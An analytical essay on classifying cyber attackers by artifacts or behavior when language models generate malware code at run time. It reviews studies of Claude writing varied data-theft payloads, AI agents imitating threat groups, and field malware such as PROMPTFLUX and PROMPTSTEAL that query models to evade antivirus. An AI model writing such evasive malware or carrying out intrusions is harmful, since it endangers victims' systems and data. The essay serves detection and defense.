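# Classifying cyber adversaries by artifacts or by behavior when code is generated at run time

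## Artifacts, behavior and code written at run time

Cyber threat intelligence is the practice of collecting and sharing evidence about attacks on computer systems so that other organizations can recognize the same attackers or methods. An analyst who finds a strange program on a server wants to know whether anyone has seen it before, what it does and who is probably behind it. To answer these questions, the analyst classifies the program by comparing artifacts or behavior. Artifacts are things an attack leaves or uses that a defender can match directly, such as a file, a domain name, a certificate or the name of a tool. Behavior is what a program or its operator does to a system, whatever code does it.

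As long as attackers reuse their code, classifying them by artifacts and by behavior tends to give the same result. Language models make this agreement less reliable. A program can use a model to generate new code while it runs (runtime code generation), and an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, can write its own tools as it works. If the code is new every time, a list of known files catches less, and the case for classifying by behavior looks stronger. How much stronger depends on what the defender can record and what the classification is for.

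### Hashes, signatures and indicators

A hash is a short value of fixed length that an algorithm computes from the whole content of a file. Identical files give identical hashes and different files almost never do, so a defender can recognize a file of any size by its hash. But changing even one bit in an unused part of the file produces an unrelated hash, so the old hash no longer identifies the file.

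A signature is a rule that matches fixed content in a file or log, such as a run of bytes that appears in every known copy of a virus. It still works when other parts of the file change, but fails when the attacker rewrites the part it matches. Attackers have long used polymorphism, which varies code without changing its function, to evade signatures. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes polymorphic malware as rewriting parts of its own code whenever it spreads to a new system, and this doesn't require a language model.

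An indicator of compromise (IoC) is an artifact that defenders share as a sign of an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives as examples the address of a server that controls malware, a file hash and the subject line of a malicious email. The guide distinguishes indicators from tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which describe how an attacker behaves. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, instead counts TTPs as a kind of indicator, so its use of the term covers both artifacts and behavior.

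The usual reference for TTPs is ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacker tactics and techniques maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. A tactic is the attacker's short-term goal, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is the general way of reaching that goal, such as copying credentials out of the operating system. A procedure is the specific way somebody did it. Behavior and artifacts are harder to separate at this level because a procedure can include the use of a particular tool, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) note in *MITRE ATT&CK*. Defenders identify tactics, techniques and procedures from a trace, the recorded sequence of system calls, processes, network connections and, for an AI agent, tool calls.

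News reports also tend to mix up the names of malware families, tools and threat groups. A malware family is a set of programs that analysts judge to share code or ancestry. A tool is software that defenders, hired testers and criminals may all use. A threat group is a set of activity that analysts attribute to the same people. Paine's document gives an example of a tool and an example of a group. The tool, Cobalt Strike, is a commercial product for authorized test attacks that real attackers also use. Defenders can spot its control servers by how they respond to certain requests. A match shows that somebody is running Cobalt Strike, but not who. The group, APT33, has been active since at least 2015, and a match on the indicators compiled for it probably means that APT33 has taken an interest in the network. But one of the tools APT33 uses, an email exploitation program called Ruler, is free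 for anyone to download.

### One script written three ways

Suppose a language model writes three versions of a script in the same programming language. Each version finds the documents in a user's folder, packs them into one compressed archive and sends the archive to a server. Version A does everything in a single loop. Version B splits the work into named functions, with comments and error messages. Version C lists the files before processing any of them, and shares no names with the other two. A company's own backup program also copies the same folder every night.

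| What the defender looks for | Version A | Version B | Version C | Nightly backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of version A | match | no match | no match | no match |
| Signature taken from version A's text | match | no match | no match | no match |
| Address of the attacker's server | match | match | match | no match |
| Trace: read documents, write archive, send it out | match | match | match | match |

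The trace groups the three versions together, which the hash does not, but it also puts the backup in that group. The server address works better than either for as long as the attacker keeps the server.

The versions leave "the same trace" only at a certain level of description. If version C handed the packing to an archiving program already on the machine, the record would show an extra process, and a rule written to match a single process would miss the activity. Strom and colleagues point out that a defender who logs every run of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, has still not covered the technique of discovering those settings, because a different command in PowerShell returns the same details. In ATT&CK, the archive script would fall under two tactics, Collection for gathering the data and Exfiltration for sending it. MITRE originally had only Exfiltration,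 and split it because attackers may gather data well before they remove it and defenders can detect the two acts in different places.

The backup is a harder problem than the extra process. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call a technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics are not enough to establish intent. They propose using context, partly by asking four questions about the event. For the archive script, these are roughly who ran it (the backup service's account or a receptionist's), what options and commands it used, when it ran (at the usual hour or once on a Sunday), and where the archive went (to the company's storage or to an address that nobody there has contacted before). They also look at the chain of events around the technique, so a new archive, a strange login and a search of shared folders on one machine can together raise an alarm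 that none of them would raise alone.

Several of those answers are artifacts. For example, an analyst who classifies by behavior still has to match addresses to find out where the data went. The method also needs the right logs. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* describes a follow-up project on the minimum set of records a defender needs to judge a given technique.

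### The Pyramid of Pain

The standard argument for preferring behavior comes from the security researcher David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). That February, the security company Mandiant had published a report on APT1, a hacking group it linked to a Chinese military unit. Bianco noticed that defenders focused on the report's long list of domain names and paid little attention to its data on more than 40 of the group's tools. He starts from the idea that detection matters because it allows a response. Quickly blocking an indicator stops the attacker from using it, so an indicator is as valuable as the trouble its loss causes the attacker. Bianco ranked six types of indicator by that measure.

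Hash values are at the bottom, since any trivial edit to a file produces a new one; Bianco thought many of them were not worth tracking. IP addresses, the numerical addresses of machines on the internet, come next. Attackers can change them at will, and those using an anonymizing service may do so without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because someone has to register them, pay for them and wait up to a day or two for them to become visible everywhere.

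Network and host artifacts are in the middle. They are distinctive marks in traffic or on a machine, such as a file with a telltale name, or an identification string with a stray space that a scanning program sends to every website it visits. (Bianco's label is narrower than the general sense of "artifact", which includes hashes and domains.) Blocking on such a mark forces the attacker to work out what exposed the program and change it, which takes time even though the change itself may be trivial. Tools are the next level up. Once a defender can recognize a tool in many ways, the attacker has to find or build another and learn to use it. Bianco also put fuzzy hashes here, which give similar values for similar files and so still match after moderate editing.

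TTPs are at the top of the pyramid. At this level, the defender responds to the act itself, such as logging in with a stolen password hash, whatever program the attacker used. Attackers who lose a technique must learn new behavior, which Bianco called the most time-consuming thing a defender can force on them. If they lose enough techniques, they can either give up or start from scratch.

Bianco's argument is a good one, but it rests on his experience as a practitioner, and he offered no data on what attackers spend. Paine restates the pyramid as a trade-off among the attacker's pain, the fragility of the indicator and its precision, but says that the exact relationship still needs research. Later writers have added time estimates. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives under an hour to recompile a file, a day or two to rent a new server and possibly months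 to redesign an operation. Bianco had given a day or two for changing domain names and treated getting a new IP address as taking almost no effort, which suggests that these figures are loose.

The closest thing to a test of whether techniques last is indirect. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) tracked how often threat reports mention each ATT&CK technique and found no significant trend for 562 of them (88.3%). This is consistent with techniques lasting, but the study counted what analysts wrote. A technique could keep appearing in reports because it is hard to replace, because nobody is blocking it, or because analysts keep looking for it.

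The upper levels of the pyramid are harder for defenders to use. False positives usually become more common toward the top, as Paine points out. A hash match is almost never a mistake, while a routine nightly backup may trigger a behavioral match. Information about the upper levels is also harder to get, as Bianco says in his later slides for the security company FireEye (2014).

Sources disagree about how AI changes the Pyramid of Pain. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* holds that the bottom is breaking down, because attackers can now change domains, scripts and fake sign-in pages automatically. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* argues that if a thousand attempts cost pennies, making each one slightly more expensive achieves little, so defenders should target what stays scarce, including tools and TTPs that lose their value once exposed. Tools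 look easier to replace than Splunk allows, however. In Bianco's account, an attacker who loses a tool has to do research, development and training to replace it, and a model that writes the replacement on request reduces all three. Changing behavior also required people to learn new techniques, and an agent that already knows many of them may have less to learn.

### Three ways AI enters an attack

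The label "AI malware" covers situations that give defenders quite different things to match. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a 2026 taxonomy from the security company, orders these situations by how much control the AI has.

With AI-generated code, a person asks a coding assistant for a program before the attack and deploys it like any other. Sophos expects existing detection to keep working because detection depends on the delivered file, though defenders should expect more variants and faster changes. If the archive script arrived this way, every victim in one campaign might receive the same file. Blocking that file by its hash after the first attack would then protect the other victims until the attacker asked for a new version.

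Malware that calls a model while running contains no archive script, only a prompt and a way to reach the model, which writes the script on the spot. The usual example from the field is LameHug, which Ukraine's incident response agency attributed to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence. Generated code may never reach the disk. In a HYAS Labs demonstration that *Living Off the LLM* recounts, a keylogger fetched necessary functions from ChatGPT and held them only in memory, leaving no file of that code to hash. The carrier program remains, and it adds two artifacts, its embedded prompt and its connection to the model's provider. Sophos rates traffic to the provider as one of the few reliable places to detect LameHug.

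When an AI agent carries out the intrusion, a human sets the goal and the agent chooses and performs the steps, so there may be no script to find. The agent could pack the documents with a program already on the machine, try another route when the upload fails, and write ten lines of code to finish the job. Two runs toward the same goal can leave traces that differ in order and detail, so the behavior begins to vary along with the code. The orchestration, meaning how separate actions are chained and directed, may stay recognizable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew a similar lesson from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse. It found that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

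Recorded Future's *AI Malware* draws the lines differently. It counts as AI malware any offensive software whose core development or runtime behavior depends on generative AI, and lists five types: LLM-Translated, LLM-Generated, LLM-Deployed, LLM-Driven and LLM-Embedded. LameHug is LLM-Driven. LLM-Embedded malware would carry its own model and make no outside calls, so the detection method that works on LameHug would fail, but Recorded Future knew of no confirmed example and Sophos still called the idea theoretical. Its size would also make it conspicuous. Sophos puts one ready-made package, which combines a model and the software to run it in a single file, at just under 4 gigabytes. None of the five types is specifically for an agent that conducts a whole intrusion. Recorded Future covers that with a second scale, which runs from experiments to campaigns with no human oversight.

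### What a classification is for

Defenders classify attacks for several purposes, and a scheme that works well for one can work badly for another. For detection, they can look for exact matches to something already seen, which is easy, or use looser matches that can catch something new but raise more false alarms. Paine's document recommends using both. With openly available malware, for example, one hash blocks every attacker who uses the same file, and other layers of defense handle recompiled versions, which have different hashes.

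Coverage is harder to measure with artifacts. It is the share of techniques, or of the procedures for performing them, that a defense can see or detect, and a count of known files doesn't show what the defense would miss in future. MITRE built ATT&CK to measure coverage. Its researchers were running adversary emulation, controlled exercises that repeat a known attacker's documented actions, and needed a common list for scoring the defenders. Strom and colleagues warn against expecting to cover every technique, let alone every procedure, since defenders can't know all the procedures in advance.

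Artifacts are easy to share because they are small and unambiguous. A hash fits in an email, and a subcontractor with basic security can load a list of hashes without hiring analysts. Johnson and colleagues quote the aim as letting "one organization's detection" become "another's prevention". Sharing file hashes can't achieve this when a model writes new code for each victim, because the second organization will never encounter the first one's hash. Organizations can still share descriptions of behavior, but the recipient has to turn them into working detections and deal with the false alarms.

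Attribution, or identifying the adversary, requires the strongest evidence. The backup problem recurs in another form because many groups share the same techniques, so Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack on ATT&CK techniques alone. AI agents can also imitate a particular group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to act as five documented groups. In the ten runs where the agents took over the test network, 55 to 80% of the techniques they used matched the profile of the group they were imitating. A defender could have detected these intrusions from the agents' behavior but blamed the wrong country based on that same behavior.

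## Laboratory measurements of how much generated code varies

The case against signatures depends on the assumption, which researchers often take for granted, that code a model writes afresh each time contains nothing stable enough to match. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi et al., 2025) describes a prototype that carries only prompts and has a model write the malicious code during the attack, and it gives polymorphic variants as the result. But a signature needs only one shared line, so it can match programs that differ almost everywhere else. Virus writers and antivirus companies fought over this long before language models could write code.

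### Viruses that rewrote themselves

Cascade, a DOS virus that researchers first isolated in 1987, encrypted most of its code but had to begin with a short decryption routine. Scanners could match this routine because it was the same in every copy. Polymorphic viruses avoided this detection by generating a new decryption routine for each copy. Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting For Metamorphic* explains that antivirus companies responded by building scanners that ran a suspect program on a simulated processor until it had decrypted itself, then matched the constant body in memory. This took a while to work well. When the polymorphic engine MtE appeared, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

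Metamorphic viruses have no constant body even in memory, because they rewrite the working code itself. Win95/Regswap changed only which processor registers its instructions used, so a search pattern with wildcards could still find it. The number of possible versions is a poor measure of how hard a virus is to detect. Win32/Ghost shuffled its ten subroutines, which allows 10! = 3,628,800 orders, yet ordinary search strings detected it. Zmist was much harder to detect. It took apart the program it infected and inserted its own instructions among the program's, so a scanner had to break the file back into instructions and follow the order of the meaningful ones.

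Wong (2006), in *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, generated viruses with four freely available construction kits and compared the sequences of machine operations in each pair. Variants from three of the kits were 60 to 75% similar on average. Variants from the fourth, NGVCK, were only 10% similar, less alike than a set of unrelated, ordinary utility programs, which averaged 35%.

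Wong then trained hidden Markov models, which learn the typical order of operations in a set of programs, on 160 NGVCK variants at a time. With a suitable threshold, each model recognized at least 90% of 40 variants it had not seen and wrongly accepted at most 7.7% of 65 other programs. *Hunting for metamorphic engines* (Wong and Stamp, 2006) reports that popular commercial scanners did not detect the highly metamorphic variants. Members of a family can therefore look unrelated by one measure and still be easy to recognize by another.

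### Two hundred payloads from one model

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurement for language models. They had Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-theft program 200 times in the scripting language Lua. The program has four stages: finding the target files, encrypting them, sending them to a server, and an integration script that runs the other three in order. For 100 of the programs, the request only described what the code had to do (the plain setting). For the other 100, it also included an instruction to differ from earlier versions and a record of those versions (the varied setting).

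Only working code counted. The file-finding module had to return the right files and skip decoys with the same names. The encryption had to be reversible without loss, and a local stand-in for the attacker's server had to receive the data uncorrupted. Finally, a script ran the whole program in a sandbox, decrypted what had arrived and compared it byte for byte with the original files.

These checks matter because broken code also varies. Hortea and colleagues tried seven small open models on the file-finding stage. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 126 passing modules in 2,480 attempts, and those modules differed from one another more than Claude's did. On inspection, they attributed the greater variation to stray text, calls to functions that don't exist and unclosed blocks.

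They measured variation in two ways. Structural distance starts from the syntax tree of a program, in which a loop, for example, is a node with its condition and its body underneath. The tree edit distance (TED) between two programs is the smallest number of steps that turns one tree into the other, where each step inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Dividing by the number of nodes in the larger tree gives a value that doesn't depend on program length:

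$$d(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TED}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

If the larger tree has 400 nodes and the conversion takes 140 edits, the distance is 0.35. This measures only syntax. *Code Roulette* (2025) notes of a related metric that programs may produce identical output despite having different structures, or behave differently despite having similar ones.

Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. A neural network trained on code, UniXcoder, converts each program to a vector $u$, and the distance between two programs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

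$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Two programs have a distance of 0 if the network maps them to vectors that point in the same direction. How well the distance reflects differences in meaning depends on what the network has learned. The table gives the average distance between pairs of programs within each setting.

| Stage | Structure, plain | Structure, varied | Embedding, plain | Embedding, varied |
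|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Integration | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

Without any request for variety, the three stages that do the main work already differed by 0.24 to 0.38 on average. Asking for variety raised these averages only slightly and mainly removed near-duplicates. Without the request, 89 of the 100 encryption modules used the same general cipher design, a Feistel network. With it, every module had its own architecture, and no two differed by less than 0.26. The request had a far larger effect on the integration script, which went from nearly a template to being as varied as the other stages.

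Hortea and colleagues also tested whether DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, could group the versions into families, as malware analysts do with new samples. DBSCAN forms a cluster wherever enough programs lie within a chosen radius of each other, and labels everything else noise. In the varied setting, it labeled 93% of the file-finding modules, 88% of the encryption modules and 90% of the integration scripts as noise.

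These percentages are good evidence that this kind of clustering breaks down on generated code, but they are a poor measure of how varied the code is. The file-finding modules were already 91% noise in the plain setting, so the request for variety made almost no difference to them. The sending modules went from 81% noise to 2%, even though their average distance increased. One reason is that 86 of the 100 varied sending modules used one of two combinations of transport protocol, encoding and connection pattern. Another is that the researchers set the radius separately for each case, choosing the value that separated the clusters best. For the sending modules, the radius was 0.05 in the plain setting and 0.35 in the varied one, and a larger radius leaves less noise.

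With embeddings, by contrast, all 100 versions fell into a single group in three of the four varied stages. Hortea and colleagues consider this bad for defenders, who can't tell the variants apart. But it could help a defender who only wants to recognize the family, provided that harmless scripts fall outside the group. The study didn't test whether they do, since it compared the payloads only with one another.

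This variety cost so little that an attacker could easily afford a new program for every victim. A validated payload cost $0.41 in model usage in the plain setting and $0.73 in the varied one, assuming the provider's discount for repeated prompt text. At full list prices, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16. The varied setting used about five times as many tokens, mostly to resend the record of earlier versions, but the average number of model calls per payload rose only from 7.5 to 7.9.

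### One signature for every version

Hortea and colleagues then looked for signatures by splitting each program into tokens (names, symbols and keywords) and searching for runs of one to ten consecutive tokens that many versions shared. For the sending module and the integration script, a single run matched all 100 versions, in both settings and at every length. The other two stages never needed more than three rules. A victim's machine would hold the code for all four stages, so one rule would have caught every payload.

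The matches came from the places where the modules connect. Every integration script loaded the other modules under the same file names, and every sending function had the same name and took the same arguments in the same order. Hortea and colleagues call this polymorphism "wide but shallow" and conclude that an analyst who captures one sample can still write a rule that detects the rest.

That conclusion needs some qualification because the researchers could identify the constant tokens by comparing 100 versions, whereas an analyst with one sample would have to guess. They also scored the rules on the same programs they had extracted them from. To limit false alarms, they discarded runs made up entirely of Lua keywords, operators and library names, but this is a weaker check than testing the rules on harmless software, which might also load a file called "cipher.lua".

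The larger problem is that the constants seem to come from the experimenters' instructions. Hortea and colleagues write that the model treats the connections between modules as immutable. A simpler explanation is that the instructions specified the module names and interfaces so that each stage could be tested and then plugged into the next. The request for variety applied to the algorithms inside the modules. The 100% detection rate is therefore largely a result of what the experimenters specified.

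The signature would probably not survive without those interfaces. Hortea and colleagues warn that generating the whole program from one prompt would eliminate them, though they did not test this. The three versions of the archive script in the previous section had no modules and no names in common, so a rule of this kind would have had nothing to match.

Whether some other constant would remain depends on whether the attacker can change it. *Polygraph* (Karp, Newsome and Song, 2005) automatically generated signatures for polymorphic worms from the fixed strings that an exploit often must contain to work. The vulnerable software requires those strings, so the attacker can't simply leave them out. The method does badly when the software requires very few. *Catch Me, If You Can* (Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna) tested it on a worm that exploited a web application flaw allowing arbitrary scripts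 to run. Polygraph's signatures either missed 16 to 18% of variants or matched about half of normal traffic.

An attacker could drop the constants in the Lua experiment, but others would be harder to remove. A real server must be able to parse what the malware sends, which limits how much the sending code can vary, whereas the experiment's stand-in server adapted to whichever protocol each version used. Malware that calls a model at run time also keeps its carrier program and embedded prompt, so analysts of samples from real networks examine those as well as the generated code.

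### Other models and languages

Hortea and colleagues studied one commercial model and one language, Lua. They chose Lua partly because its small standard library forces a model to write its own logic, which leaves more room for variation. Other languages may well give lower figures. They also analyzed only the text of the programs, not what the programs do when they run, which the experiments on behavioral detection examine.

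Later work on harmless code replicates part of the result. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) used nearly the same structural measure on three sets of programming exercises, with an open model of 4 billion parameters. When the model solved an exercise several times independently, its correct solutions differed by 0.05 to 0.07, far below the 0.24 to 0.38 that Claude produced in the plain setting. When it could see its earlier attempts and was told to write something different, the distance rose to between 0.33 and 0.45. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, had a smaller effect. On one set of exercises, it increased the distance from 0.07 to 0.175 at the temperature where the model solved the most problems.

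Showing a model its previous answers seems to produce structural variety, but how much a model varies its code without being asked may depend on the model or the task. The exercises are mostly short and may have one obvious solution, while an encryption module can take many forms. The smaller model may also repeat itself more. These two experiments can't separate the explanations because the model, the language and the task all differed between them.

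*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering twelve models, five languages and 224 contest problems. It measured similarity with CodeBLEU, a score that combines shared text, syntax and data flow. In C++, solutions from the same model scored 0.76 on average, and solutions from different models scored 0.55. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.67 to 0.88, so Claude's figures can't be assumed to hold for other models. Changing the prompt shifted similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. This seems to conflict with the other two studies, probably because that prompt did not show the model its earlier answers.

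If each model writes code in a consistent style, defenders might be able to detect that style. Tihanyi, Cherif and Dubniczky (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. The classifiers still worked after the comments were removed and the code was heavily transformed. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences among four models in four languages. These differences give defenders a stable signal, but they identify the model rather than the attacker, so a rule based on them would also flag code from ordinary developers who use the same model.

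Some results look much worse for defenders. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) cites work by Akil and colleagues (2025), who used a model to rewrite existing malware one function at a time and evaded a machine-learning detector in up to 91% of attempts. Their variants can also evade antivirus engines, according to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026). These findings are compatible with the single signature that matched every Lua payload, because Akil and colleagues tested whether existing detectors still recognize malware after a rewrite, while Hortea and colleagues wrote new rules after seeing the generated code. The Android paper proposes that defenders generate such variants in advance and train detectors on them.

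## What malware collected in the field shows

Hortea and colleagues set the task for the Lua payloads and probably also told the model how the modules should fit together. In the field, attackers make those choices, and the evidence about them comes from security companies, which collect malware from customers' machines and public repositories. In June 2025, Google's analysts identified two programs that call a language model as they run.

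### Programs that call a model

PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other malware, written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes its "Thinking Robot" module, which periodically requests new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software. In one version, the developer had disabled the function that would install the new code, so the program only logged the model's answers. Another version has Gemini rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. Google classes PROMPTFLUX as experimental and found it unable to compromise a device.

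A hash of the hourly version would be out of date within an hour, but some of the file's contents have to survive each rewrite. The prompt instructs Gemini to keep the decoy installer, the instructions for the next rewrite and the API key, a string that identifies an account to the model's provider. A copy without the key or the instructions could not produce another copy, whereas the Lua payloads don't need their shared names. Gemini might still encode the retained parts differently each time, and Google gives no figures on how much successive copies differ.

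PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for LameHug, malware that APT28 used in Ukraine. It is disguised as an image generator. While the victim types descriptions of pictures, the program sends prompts to an open model through the hosting service Hugging Face, runs the one-line Windows commands the model returns, and sends the results to the attackers' server. It uses one prompt to get commands that collect information about the computer and another to get commands that copy office documents and text files from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a model in a live operation.

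PROMPTSTEAL leaves much less room for variation than PROMPTFLUX. The model can word a copy command in several ways, but the prompts name the folder where the documents should go and the text file for the system information. The commands should leave the same files in the same place on every machine. A defender who has read the prompts in one sample knows where to look for them on other machines, at least until the attackers edit the prompts.

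Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described more programs of this kind in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The February edition covers HONESTCUE, and the May edition covers PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET had found first.

| Program | What the model supplies | What the program carries | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program's source | Key, decoy installer, rewriting instructions | Experimental |
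| PROMPTSTEAL | One-line Windows commands | Prompts, access tokens that are probably stolen | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for passwords and keys on the victim's machine | Prompt | Used in operations |
| HONESTCUE | C# code that downloads and starts another program | Prompts | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on an Android phone | Prompt, default key and server address | Not present on Google Play |

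HONESTCUE compiles the generated code in memory and never writes it to disk as a file. Google's evidence for it consists of many slightly different samples from a single uploader, which suggests that one person or a small group was testing it against antivirus engines. QUIETVAULT steals developers' credentials and runs its prompt through AI command-line tools the victim has already installed. The attacker therefore needs no API key, and any traffic to a model comes from a program the victim normally uses.

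### Prompts, keys and endpoints

Malware that relies on a commercial model usually needs a key and a prompt, and researchers can search for both. *LABScon25 Replay* describes how Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro did this at SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. Keys from the same provider share a format, and OpenAI's, for example, contain a fixed identifier. The two researchers wrote rules for these formats in YARA, a standard language for signatures, and searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines. The rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

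Most of the files were not malicious, and were mainly accidental leaks according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers therefore concentrated on files with several keys. Cyber Security News explains the extra keys as spares in case one stops working. The researchers also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether its intent was malicious.

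MalTerminal is a Windows program that has GPT-4 write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* describes it as the earliest known malware of this type and dates it to before November 2023 because it uses an OpenAI interface that is now deprecated. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it, and it may have been a tool for authorized testing.

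A provider that learns of a malicious key can revoke it, which cuts off model access for every copy of the malware that depends on it. But PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key or server address through its control channel without reinstalling it. Defenders can look for that channel too. Replacement keys are not hard to get, since Google describes a black market in stolen ones. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that attackers want stolen keys because commercial providers close abusive accounts and paying for an account leaves a trail that investigators can follow.

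An attacker who runs an open model doesn't need an API key, but has to accept a weaker model or pay for a machine that can run a good one. Intezer rates the models sold on underground forums well below the leading commercial ones. The malware file may also still contain the prompts. PromptLock, an academic proof of concept that ESET discovered in August 2025, uses an open model. Dongaonkar, in *AI Meets Ransomware*, still found plain-language prompts in its file.

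The endpoint, the network address that receives requests to a model, is weaker evidence than a key. Connections to a model provider are routine in a company where staff use AI all day. In November 2025, Akamai described malware that disguised its control traffic as calls to a model's endpoint, so a match may not even show that a model was involved. A connection from a machine that shouldn't need AI, such as a payroll server, is more suspicious, but a defender has to know what the machine is for. An attacker can hide the provider by sending requests through their own server, but they then have to rent and protect it, which is the ordinary burden of infrastructure in Bianco's pyramid.

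Prompts are easy to disguise. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a PROMPTSTEAL variant that encodes its prompt. This defeats a search for readable text, though an analyst who runs the program can probably still recover the prompt when it is sent to the model. HONESTCUE is a harder case because its prompts are readable but look harmless. They request short C# programs that download and run a file, and Google did not consider them malicious by themselves. A classifier that judges the intent of prompts might well miss them.

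Some researchers want defenders to share suspicious prompts as they share hashes. The security researcher Thomas Roccia calls these "indicators of prompt compromise". Anvilogic quotes a definition of them as patterns in prompts that suggest somebody is misusing a model. They include attempts to override a model's safeguards and requests for malicious code. Defenders at a victim's company rarely see such prompts unless they recover a sample that contains them, so model providers hold most of the evidence. A post in the AI Incident Database notes that an Anthropic report on misuse left out the exact prompts, so outsiders had to guess at them to write detection rules.

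Prompts can also be matched by artifact or by behavior. dogesec argues that an indicator containing one exact sentence is too brittle, and prefers rules in Roccia's tool NOVA, which describe what a prompt is meant to do. An exact-sentence indicator fails once the attacker rephrases the sentence, just as a hash fails once the file changes. A NOVA rule should still match a rephrased prompt, but it is likely to raise more false alarms, since a student or an authorized tester may make the same request as a criminal.

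AI agents can leave a fuller record. Trend Micro recovered session logs from a botnet, a network of infected machines, whose operator told an AI in Russian what to do, for example to check which machines were online. The operator never typed commands into the botnet's control program. The logs show both the operator's requests and the commands the AI issued in response. An attacker can eliminate this artifact by not leaving logs where others can find them.

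### Habits of style

Most attackers who use AI have it write the code before the malware runs, and that code often keeps traces of the model's style. Typical traces are tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji, and citation markers that the Chinese model DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web. The security company Arctic Wolf wrote YARA rules to detect these traces and ran them over several malware repositories. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the rules matched 22,331 distinct files.

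A rule for emoji in batch files (simple Windows scripts) accounted for 30% of the matches, and a more general emoji rule another 9%. Runtime calls to a model accounted for about 8%, and embedded keys about 7%. Arctic Wolf describes most of the runtime use as primitive tasks, such as generating names or messages.

The 22,331 files don't show how much malware is AI-written, because Arctic Wolf counted only files with the marks it was looking for. The rules would miss AI-written code whose author had removed the comments and emoji, which takes almost no effort. They would also match scripts by people who use emoji. Monthly submissions jumped from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf links to the release of DeepSeek R1 that January, and then moved between about 1,300 and 2,450 with no steady growth.

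Signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company takes this as a sign of evasion or new construction, which is plausible, but some of the files may have been failed experiments or harmless uploads. Some of the 92 scripts Arctic Wolf examined by hand could not work at all. A common mistake was to load the password-stealing program Mimikatz as if it were a Python library, which makes the script crash before it does anything harmful.

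Some artifacts are specific enough to identify one malware family. Google found that COINBAIT, a phishing kit probably built with an AI coding platform, consistently starts its log messages with the same distinctive prefix, and called these messages a unique fingerprint for the kit. Attempts to disguise malware can also leave artifacts. LONGSTREAM, malware used against Ukrainian organizations, contains large amounts of inactive, AI-written code that makes it look like an administrative tool. It includes 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, which no ordinary tool needs.

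Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion that the security company investigated in June 2026 and that included an AI-written script. The attacker logged in to a Windows server over remote desktop with stolen credentials and put tools in the folder C:\ProgramData. Within minutes, they ran a PowerShell script that mapped the network's users and computers. About half an hour later, they introduced s5cmd, a legitimate program for copying files to and from Amazon's cloud storage that attackers often use to steal data. They then searched for more shared folders with SharpShares, a known tool.

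The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker pasted error messages back into a chat until the code ran. The script tried five ways of finding the server that manages the network, and one of them still contained the model's example server name. It also produced a formatted web page summarizing the stolen data.

Huntress concludes that such a script will probably never appear again in the same form, so defenders should concentrate on behavior. That is probably true of the exact file, but the company examined one script from one intrusion and didn't search for similar ones. Another attacker who gave the same model a similar request might get a script with the same structure and output file names. Nogueira and colleagues found that a model's separate solutions to the same programming problem tend to resemble each other.

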